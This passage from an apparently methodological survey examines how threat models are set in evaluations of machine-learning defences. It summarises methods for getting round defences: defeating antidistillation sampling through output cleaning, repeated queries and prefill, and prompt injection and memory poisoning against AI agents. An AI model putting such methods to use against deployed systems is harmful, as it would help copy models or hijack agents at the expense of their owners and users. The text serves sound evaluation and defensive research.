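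An even simpler method is to submit unmodified inputs until the model makes a mistake. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this easier. If mistakes are independent, ten unmodified images have a $1-0.936^{10}\approx 48\%$ chance of producing at least one error from the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, but only about a 5% chance with the best ordinary classifier.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with the others on this point and argued separately in it that the number of errors usually matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. Developers should therefore estimate how often attackers will appear, since it is unrealistic to assume that they are always present or never present.

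### How common attacks must be to justify a robust model

A simple calculation shows what this estimate decides. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that come from attackers. Suppose that an ordinary model gets all of these wrong, while a robust model has an accuracy of $r$ on them but loses $z$ in clean accuracy. If every error costs the same, the two models do equally well when

$$(1-p)\,z=p\,r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{z}{z+r}.$$

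For the two CIFAR-10 models above, $z$ is 5.9 points and $r$ is 75.28%, so the robust model is the better choice only if more than about 7.3% of inputs are attacks. Goodfellow gave a similar threshold, 7.1%, for a different defence. The 7.1% figure relied on an attack with only 10 steps, and a stronger attack would have lowered $r$ and so raised the threshold.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, derive a related condition by assuming that the robust model is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Adversarial training can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies against building robust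 models and suggest managing the risk in other ways, such as using cryptographic signatures to help protect training data from poisoning.

If an error under attack does $k$ times as much damage as an ordinary error, the threshold becomes $z/(z+kr)$. With $k=100$, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls from 7.3% of inputs to about 0.08%. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a customer who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. Their advice to most companies therefore depends on $k$, which can differ by orders of magnitude between applications.

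### What real attackers do

Companies seldom know how often they face such attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any of them involved adversarial examples. They also studied three cases from industry.

A security company shared data from its deep learning detector of phishing websites with Apruzzese and colleagues. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, attackers had used simple tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used gradients.

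This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It would have missed any attack that made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

Another case was Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers. The top layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, partly with methods that don't use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused a rejection. An attack on the deep learning model alone wouldn't face most of these obstacles.

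The remaining case was a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Suppose a query costs one cent and an hour of skilled work costs \$50. The winners' 288 fewer queries saved \$2.88, which would pay for less than four minutes of work, so someone attacking for profit might well prefer the third-place team's method.

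Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Eighty-eight were about adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, which covered only expenses, and none measured human effort. Half of the 88 released their source code.

### Threat models based on cost

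Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include the costs of attack and defence, counting people's time as well as queries and computation. An attack makes financial sense only if

$$s\,V>C,$$

where $s$ is the chance of success, $V$ is what success is worth to the attacker and $C$ is the cost of trying. Suppose that a phishing page earns \$100 if it gets past the detector and costs \$40 to make. If 90% of such pages get through, each brings in \$90 on average and the attack pays. If a defence reduces the share to 30%, the average falls to \$30 and the attack loses money, although the defence still misses nearly a third of the pages.

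Apruzzese and colleagues therefore see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, whom they consider more common. A white-box test might reduce such a defence's accuracy to zero without measuring how the defence affects most attackers' profits.

Evidence from industry supports part of this criticism. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared the access their systems allow with the access that six common types of attack require. All six types were relevant in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers could alter more of the training data, or send more queries, than real systems usually permit. Systems generally either let people query the model and see its outputs or gave no access at all.

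The survey covers access that companies knowingly allow, so it may miss what an attacker could gain through a leak or a break-in. A low query limit also doesn't make a system safe. Grosse and colleagues note that some attacks, such as DPAttack, need few queries. Their results support testing query attacks at realistic limits but don't justify leaving them out.

### Where the research effort goes

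*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that a decade of research on adversarial robustness has yet to show much practical impact. It notes that the 2013 paper that drew attention to adversarial examples in neural networks has more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of which concern adversarial examples in image classification. It adds that the risk may change as vision models gain more direct control over physical systems.

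*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that reviewers accept attacks with generous assumptions but expect defences to be nearly perfect. One attack it examines targets software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker is assumed to be a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model's parameters and at least 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A typical doctor sees about 140 patients in a seven-day week, which would produce far fewer entries than that even if each patient accounted for several. IT staff might have the necessary access, but they could then bypass the detector entirely.

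*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) offers another explanation for the number of attack papers. Researchers can attack a neural network by using fairly accessible laboratory equipment to measure physical signals from the hardware, but protecting it may require new hardware. University researchers are better placed to demonstrate a weakness than to build and maintain a product that fixes it.

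### The system around the model

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. It reports that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all of the model's parameters. Many weaknesses lay in the code that combined the outputs of several models. For instance, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process data it was never meant to handle, a problem that making each model more accurate would not fix.

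Evtimov and colleagues recommend designing systems so that a small effort by the defender requires a much larger effort from the attacker. A system could stop responding after several suspicious inputs, or take its images from a camera so that nobody can edit the pixels directly. With video, it could also check whether predictions change erratically from frame to frame, as they did for physical objects designed to fool the model.

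Locking out suspicious users works only if attackers have to practise on the live system. Someone with a leaked copy of the model can practise in private and submit only the finished input. In an experiment in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, attackers had no copy. Without monitoring, Square Attack eventually fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in all 100 trials. When Blacklight checked for similarities among the last 50 queries, the attack succeeded before detection in only 13. Attackers who sent enough harmless queries between their attack steps could still succeed almost every time, but they needed many more queries.

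### The case of network intrusion detection

Network intrusion detectors look for signs of attack in the traffic entering or crossing an organisation's network. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) lists what an outsider would need to fool one that uses machine learning. These systems send their alerts to the network's managers, so the outsider gets no answers to queries. The outsider also doesn't know which features the model computes from the traffic. Changing a packet to alter one feature may alter others, and the altered traffic must still work and do its damage.

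They identify three more practical approaches, each with a drawback.

- **Adding random bytes** requires no knowledge of the model, but it can make malicious traffic easier to detect.
- **Inferring the detector's behaviour from response times or processor use** takes prolonged access to the network, and these signals also vary for unrelated reasons.
- **Training a surrogate on intercepted traffic** requires suitable data. The study that proposed this approach assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training set.

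elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining makes an attacker's knowledge out of date. They built three detectors, retrained them daily and attacked them with FGSM and two iterative gradient methods. Attacks computed on the current model greatly reduced accuracy. When they used gradients from the previous day's model, every detector had more than 90% accuracy.

An attack computed on yesterday's model is a transfer attack with an unusually good surrogate. Ordinary gradient attacks transferred poorly in the experiment, but the attacker did not allow for retraining, which they could have done by looking for changes that worked on several days' models at once. Nasr and colleagues found that combining many surrogates was nearly as effective as a white-box attack against a private version of Gmail's file classifier. Retraining may still protect a network, but testing this requires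 an attacker who expects the network to be retrained.

In a later paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) deliberately assume a white-box attacker. They call such access highly unrealistic, but reason that a detector that resists this attacker should do even better against a real one. They tested about 2,200 neural network configurations. The most promising design had one hidden layer, 30 input features and ReLU, a function that replaces negative values inside the network with zero. Attacks that changed each numerical feature by up to half a standard deviation succeeded less than 30% of the time against this design, but more than half the time against much deeper ReLU networks that had adversarial training and used all 123 features.

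The paper assumes a strong attacker but tests only FGSM and two closely related iterative methods, which are not strong attacks. It attributes ReLU's advantage to gradient masking. Until someone tries attacks that get around the masking, the result doesn't support the inference that the detector would do better against weaker attackers. The comparison also leaves out an adversarially trained version of the small network, so it can't show that the simpler design can replace adversarial training.

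### When strong attacks become cheap

Some developers give everyone white-box access to a model, as Google did with Gmail's file classifier. Products built on open-weight language models are exposed in the same way. In these cases, an attacker with full knowledge of the model is realistic, although other parts of the product may remain hidden.

Attackers can also do without gradients. In response to the claim that real attackers don't compute them, Nasr and colleagues describe an attacker who uses fuzzing, which means trying many random changes and keeping the best. This attacker follows much the same strategy as a gradient attack but has less guidance on which changes to try. Evidence that criminals don't compute gradients therefore doesn't justify ignoring the weaknesses that gradient attacks find.

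AI agents reduce the skilled work an attack requires, as the experiments in *AutoAdvExBench* and *Claudini* showed. In the phishing example, a tool that cut the cost of a page from \$40 to \$10 would make the attack profitable again, even if only 30% of pages got through. A threat model based on cost therefore needs updating as tools improve.

Those experiments measure what agents can do, not how often criminals use them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in *AutoAdvExBench* that attackers are unlikely to need advanced language models where easy exploits are common. Making sophisticated attacks easier matters most once a company has stopped simple ones, such as blurred logos and misspelled names.

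### What each position implies for a protocol

The two sides often answer different questions. A white-box test checks whether adversarial examples still exist within a stated budget, while a test with likely attackers measures how often a particular system fails and what resources the attacker needs to cause each failure. Success in one test doesn't guarantee success in the other. The digit classifier resisted small changes but failed when someone drew a line across the image. Gmail's secret-key defence makes attacks harder for outsiders, but it would not stop someone who had the key.

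Carlini and colleagues disagree with Apruzzese and colleagues about the value of a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers. In 2019, Carlini's group called stopping an attacker unaware of the defence a bare minimum, whereas Apruzzese's group considers defences against attackers with limited knowledge worthwhile. For a company, the cost argument favours the second position, provided the company has measured the costs and can replace the defence if its details leak. That argument doesn't support a general claim that a method makes models robust.

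The dispute over research priorities is harder to settle. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that worst-case tests also serve purposes other than security, and Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting work on small changes as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Goodfellow and colleagues had intended such changes as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions did not seem to carry over to other threat models. Researchers who give this justification should therefore test their methods on changes outside the limits used in training.

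The appropriate protocol depends on the claim.

| Claim | Attacker to assume | What to attack | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method removes adversarial examples within a budget | Full knowledge and enough computation for the attack to stop improving | The model and the whole defence | Worst-case accuracy and the loss of clean accuracy |
| A product withstands its usual attackers | The access, skills and tools found in past incidents, with no limit on the size of changes unless the attacker's goal requires one | The whole product, including monitoring and human review | Success rate, money, working hours, queries and blocked accounts |
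| A product would survive a leak | Full knowledge of everything except secrets that the company can quickly replace | A private copy first, then the live product | Damage before the company detects the attack and the time needed to recover |

For the second claim, evaluators should begin with the attacks that take the least effort, such as unmodified inputs, cropping and edits by people who know the business. They can also develop the defence against some types of change and keep others for the final test, as Gilmer and colleagues recommend. Past incidents are only a starting point for choosing the attacker, because criminals who find that cropping no longer works will try something else.

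## How an unstated threat model misleads readers

If a paper calls a defence effective without describing the attacker, readers have to imagine one. A researcher may picture the attack used in the experiments, while a company planning to deploy the defence may picture the customer most determined to defeat it. Both can accept the paper's numbers and come to very different conclusions about how effective the defence is.

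### One defence against four attackers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to a language model often want to stop competitors from copying its abilities this way. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) is a defence that alters the teacher's outputs so students learn less from them. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and ADS makes the teacher more likely to pick tokens that would harm a student trained on them. It estimates the harm with a small stand-in student. A stronger setting harms students more but also makes the teacher's answers worse for paying customers.

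In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested ADS with the same models as its developers and the same data, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They concentrated on five settings at which the teacher still solves at least 70% of the problems, a loss of up to about 20 percentage points. In the original evaluation, when the teacher lost that much accuracy, the student's accuracy fell by about 40%, which left it worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's outputs.

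Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by three properties.

- **Query budget:** the total number of requests the attacker can send to the teacher.
- **Data budget:** the number of different prompts the attacker has.
- **Interface profile:** what the service lets users send, how the provider processes the answer, and what the service returns.

An attacker with 100 prompts and 200 queries can send every prompt twice, or use most of the extra queries on the hardest prompts. Work on the attacker's own computers, such as cleaning up the outputs or training the student model, doesn't count towards either budget because the provider can't limit it.

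The original evaluation implicitly assumed an attacker with 5,231 prompts who sends each one once, receives only text, and trains the student model on that text unchanged. Libon and colleagues used the same prompts and varied the other assumptions.

| Attacker | Result for ADS |
|---|---|
| Sends each prompt once and uses the outputs unchanged | Strong protection. At the stronger settings, training on the outputs makes the student worse. |
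| Has the same access but deletes repetitions | Weaker protection. At all five settings, training on the outputs makes the student better. |
| Also has twice as many queries | Almost no protection at the three weakest settings |
| Has a larger query budget and can choose the first word of each answer | Almost no protection at any of the five settings |

Cleaning helps because ADS often makes the teacher repeat nonsense, sometimes until the answer reaches its maximum length. A simple program can delete the repetitions without knowing how ADS works. An attacker who does this has the same access that the original evaluation allowed, so that evaluation overestimated the defence even under its own assumptions.

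Extra queries help because the attacker can ask again when the teacher gets a problem wrong. Asking again within the original query budget made little difference, since each repeat used up a query that could have gone to a new problem. The attacker must also be able to recognise wrong answers, which is easy for problems with known solutions but would be harder for tasks such as writing essays.

The attacker used prefill, a feature that lets a user write the beginning of the model's answer, to make every answer start with "First". ADS can change the teacher's choice most easily when several tokens are about equally likely, and fixing the first word made the teacher more certain of what came next. Using prefill raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every query budget. DeepSeek's service offers prefill, but Anthropic removed it from its Claude models starting with Opus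 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

A provider who relied on the original result and deployed ADS on a service with prefill could therefore have almost no protection. The experiments cover one defence, one dataset and one student model, and Libon and colleagues did not look for the strongest attack. The results still show that ADS works against some plausible attackers but not others.

### A budget based on what honest users spend

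Libon and colleagues also propose a way to choose the query budget. Because ADS makes the teacher's answers worse, an honest customer who needs a correct answer sometimes has to ask again. They see no reason to allow an attacker fewer queries per prompt than this customer needs. If $D$ is the number of prompts and $k$ is the average number of queries needed for a correct answer, the matched-utility budget is

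$$Q=D\,k.$$

Suppose that half the problems are hard and that, with the defence on, the teacher has a 90% chance of solving each easy problem and a 50% chance of solving each hard one. An honest user then needs an average of about 1.1 queries for an easy problem and 2 for a hard one, or about 1.56 overall. For 5,231 prompts, the matched budget is about 8,100 queries.

A stronger setting causes more wrong answers, which raises $k$ and therefore the attacker's budget. Libon and colleagues estimated from the budgets they had tested that, at the stronger of the five settings, the student recovered almost all the accuracy it would have had without ADS. Their estimate of $k$ excludes problems the teacher failed to solve in 16 attempts, so the true matched budget would be larger.

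A provider might still be able to tell an honest customer who repeats a few questions from an attacker who repeats thousands. A limit on queries per account would then be part of the defence, and the paper should state the limit. But attackers can get around such limits. According to Libon and colleagues, OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek sent queries through third parties to avoid detection.

### Letting the dataset set the attacker's budget

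The original budget of 5,231 queries is simply 70% of GSM8K. Libon and colleagues found that in seven papers on defences of this kind, the attacker likewise sends each prompt in a benchmark once and trains a student model on the unprocessed answers. One of the seven also gives the attacker the probabilities of possible tokens.

The size of a benchmark depends on what its makers could collect, which has little to do with what an attacker can afford. Libon and colleagues recommend comparing the attacker's budget with the cost of the attacker's best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch. If training would cost \$1 million and each query costs one cent, an attacker could spend \$50,000 on five million queries and still save \$950,000. A test with 5,231 queries, costing about \$52, would be weak evidence about that attacker. The number of prompts needs a separate estimate,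 because good prompts are expensive to write and an attacker can't always buy more.

The interface profile should match the service where the defence will run, and the provider should repeat the test whenever the service changes. A study that compares several attacks also needs to give them the same access. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that published jailbreaks assume different capabilities, and some require the attacker to change the developer's standing instructions to the model. It therefore considers only attackers who control a single user message, and gives similar attacks the same number of queries.

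### Assuming an attacker who does not know the defence

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested defences against an attacker who was unaware of them. They did so only to show that some failed even against this very weak attacker. Carlini and colleagues report that the two now regret not stating this purpose explicitly, and discourage researchers from citing the 2017 paper to justify assuming an unaware attacker.

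A defence that fails this test can be ruled out, but one that passes may still fail against an attacker who learns how it works.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, describe HAMP, a defence that illustrates the problem. It is meant to stop membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Most such attacks use the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on examples it trained on. HAMP replaces the confidence scores with random ones but keeps the classes in the same order. This disrupts attacks that use the scores, but an informed attacker can use the predicted label alone, which HAMP leaves unchanged. Earlier work had already shown that defences of this type are vulnerable to label-only attacks.

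*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests defences that try to hide which data developers used to build a language model's list of tokens. It measures attacks by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect identification. Against a defence that removes rare tokens, the best informed attack still had an AUC of 0.761 at a moderate setting, and about 0.591 when the defence removed about 115,000 tokens. At the scale of real products, no defence in the study reduced informed attacks to guessing.

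### Reporting an average when the claim concerns the worst case

An average measure of privacy can hide a complete failure to protect one person. Aerni and colleagues imagine a "defence" that announces whether one particular person's record is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, but an evaluator who averages over everyone would hardly notice. With 50,000 records and false alarms allowed for at most 0.1% of people outside the training data, an attack would identify at most 0.102% of the people in it. Adding more records would make the average look better without helping the exposed person.

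Aerni and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure how reliably an attack recognised each training image at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The attack recognised 4% of training images in the usual evaluation over the whole dataset, but it recognised the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The most vulnerable images tended to have wrong labels or unusual content, such as a boat on land.

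A defence that promises to protect every individual must protect the most vulnerable one. Training 20,000 models to test each defence would take too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues added 500 unusual examples to the training data and measured the attack's success only on those. They tested five defences with attacks adapted to each, and found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation had shown. None of the five did as well as DP-SGD, an older method that limits each example's influence on training and adds noise. They had tuned DP-SGD for similar accuracy, which left its mathematical privacy guarantee too weak to be meaningful.

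Averages can also mislead in tests of AI agents. Suppose an evaluator runs 10 prompt injections on each of 90 cases, and 90 of the 900 attempts succeed. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can try all ten injections on each case would break 9 cases if the successes all fall in those 9, or all 90 if each case has one success. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, reports both averages over runs and the number of cases in which at least one attack succeeded. It also compares two groups of attacks that get the same number of attempts per case.

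An average is the right measure for some claims, such as an estimate of how many fraudulent messages a filter will let through in a month. A paper has to make clear whether its claim is of this kind.

### Claiming general robustness from one kind of test

Researchers often call an adversarially trained image classifier "robust" after testing it only on small pixel changes. Readers may then expect it to do better on new photographs, but Taori and colleagues found little or no such benefit on ImageNetV2. Carlini and colleagues advise developers who claim general robustness to test rotated and shifted images, common corruptions such as blur, and increasing amounts of random noise. They warn against training on these changes, because the test would then cover only problems the developers had prepared for.

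A claim can also be too broad when its data come from a single source. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, built two datasets to show this for Android malware. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store. One also contained 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and the other contained 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store.

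| Detector | Malware caught, Chinese stores | Malware caught, Google's store |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS | 88.3% | 73.4% |

The web address of Google's store was one of the five features that best identified harmless apps, so the classifier had partly learned where apps came from. DREBIN's overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 99.4% to 98.0%, because only one app in eleven was malicious. A paper that reported only the accuracy on the dataset with Chinese malware would greatly overstate how well the detector recognises malware in general.

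### Claiming a break outside the stated limits

Attack papers can mislead too. An attack that exceeds a defence's stated limits may reveal a real weakness, but it does not refute the defence's claim.

Some image classifiers issue certificates, which are proofs that no change up to a given size would alter the label of a particular image. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) introduces an attack that makes large changes which people hardly notice. The classifier then mislabels the altered image and issues a certificate for the wrong label, which shows that a certified label can be incorrect. The certificate can still be valid, because it covers only small further changes to the altered image. The paper acknowledges that the attack does not invalidate the certificates, but someone who reads only the title would probably think that it does.

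A later version of the 2018 paper *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* discusses this attack and calls the altered images "technically outside the adversarial model" but also realistic. This description is fair because it separates what was claimed for the defence from what its users might need.

Researchers can test a defence outside its stated threat model as long as they say so. Carlini and colleagues cite *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) as an example. The defence limits the change to each pixel, whereas the attack measures the total change over all pixels. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests published jailbreak defences with attacks aimed at each one, and describes this as a harder test than the original ones and "not a correction of the original papers".

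### How common the problem is

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that applied machine learning to security problems, such as detecting malware or network attacks. The papers came from the four leading security conferences over ten years. More than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls covered in the review, and the papers discussed only 22% of these instances.

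In this review, a paper has an "inappropriate threat model" if its researchers did not properly consider attacks on the learning system itself. A paper on a malware detector would qualify if its researchers never asked whether malware authors could fool the detector or poison its training data. Arp and colleagues chose the papers to represent many topics rather than at random, so the share is only a rough guide to the field. But two reviewers judged each paper independently and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. Of 135 authors contacted afterwards, 49 replied, and their agreement with the findings averaged 63%.

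*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and found that their threat models were inconsistent. The vast majority tested only attackers who can change the labels of training examples, although attackers who leave the labels correct are more realistic. The defences' assumptions differed so much that Abad and colleagues could not use a single threat model in their own experiments.

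In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They did not count missing threat models, but they looked for nine other pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances found. More than a fifth of the papers drew conclusions about models that the tested models did not represent. Evertz and colleagues also found that versions of a model with the same name can differ in how well they resist jailbreaks, so a threat model should identify the exact version.

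The current version of *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) covers 289 publications from January 2021 to June 2026 that use generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic artificial data, to defend computer systems. The review classed the main threat as "general or unspecified" in 67.8% of them, including 179 of the 200 on threat detection. This category also includes papers with deliberately general aims, so it overstates how many leave the threat out.

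Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues also match each type of claim to the evidence it needs. Developers who claim that a method makes a system harder to attack should specify the attacker's knowledge and budget and report results on ordinary data. Those who claim that a detector copes with new threats should test it on, for example, data from a later period or from new devices, instead of splitting one dataset at random. Those who claim privacy should measure leakage directly or prove a limit on it.

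Evaluations of AI agents often leave the time span of an attack out of the threat model. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that persist from one session to another. In one such attack, text planted in an agent's memory can change what the agent does weeks later. An agent could therefore pass every benchmark in the survey and still be vulnerable to this attack.

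These surveys count different things, so their percentages can't show whether researchers have become more careful.

### What early work can claim

Researchers with a new idea may not yet know which attackers it would stop, and working out a detailed threat model before the first experiment could waste effort if the method doesn't work. Critics also say that reviewers already expect more of defences than of attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* found an average of 2.15 attack papers for every defence paper across the 15 broader surveys for which it could calculate a ratio. Expecting the first paper on a defence to cover every plausible attacker could worsen this imbalance.

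An early paper can claim that a method stopped particular attacks on a particular model, with a measured loss in ordinary performance. It shouldn't call the method "robust" or "secure", because those words cover attacks that nobody has tried. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a small study that mostly used simple programs in place of real language models, limits its claims of effectiveness to "the tested probes". *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* likewise identifies the one defence for which it lacked the resources for an adaptive test. In their review, Arp and colleagues did not count a pitfall against researchers who had narrowed their claims to allow for it.

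Describing the attacker takes little space. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses one sentence to exclude attackers who have the training data, retrain the model or use prefill. Anyone running a service with prefill can then see that the results may not apply to it. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, asks security researchers more generally to report the conditions under which a result would not hold.

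Libon and colleagues want papers that mainly contribute a defence to report results for several attackers. That is reasonable when developers recommend the defence for real use, but an exploratory paper can start with one attacker, as long as it describes that attacker.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Consider this sentence from an invented abstract:

> "Our filter, MailGuard, makes AI agents robust to prompt injection."

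It leaves out what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and no experiment could clearly refute it. A precise version is longer:

> "MailGuard protects an agent that reads a user's e-mail. We assume an attacker knows how MailGuard works but not its parameters, writes one e-mail that the agent will read, and may revise it up to 200 times after seeing whether the agent forwarded a private file. We claim such an attacker succeeds in at most 10% of our 300 public test tasks. Our strongest attacks, by an automated search and two skilled testers, together succeeded in 15 tasks with MailGuard and 210 without it. The agent completed 71% of users' ordinary tasks with MailGuard and 74% without it. We did not test attackers who send several e-mails or alter the agent's memory."

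The claim allows a rate of 10%, twice the measured 5%, because the developers' own attacks may have missed some weaknesses. A critic can refute it by getting the file forwarded in more than 30 of the 300 tasks within the same limits. The figures without MailGuard show that the attacks work on an undefended agent, and the completion rates show how much the protection interferes with users' tasks.

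When reading a claim like this, it helps to check the following points:

- what the attacker is trying to achieve, and how the evaluators decided whether an attempt succeeded
- whether the attacker knew about the defence and designed attacks against it
- whether the limits on queries and data come from a real constraint or just from the size of a benchmark
- which features of the service the attacker could use, and whether the deployed service has others
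- whether the attacker did the free work that a real one would do, such as cleaning up outputs
- whether a claim about every user or every input rests on an average
- whether each kind of robustness in the claim has its own test
- for a reported break, whether the attack stayed within the limits that the developers had stated
- what result would show that the claim is false
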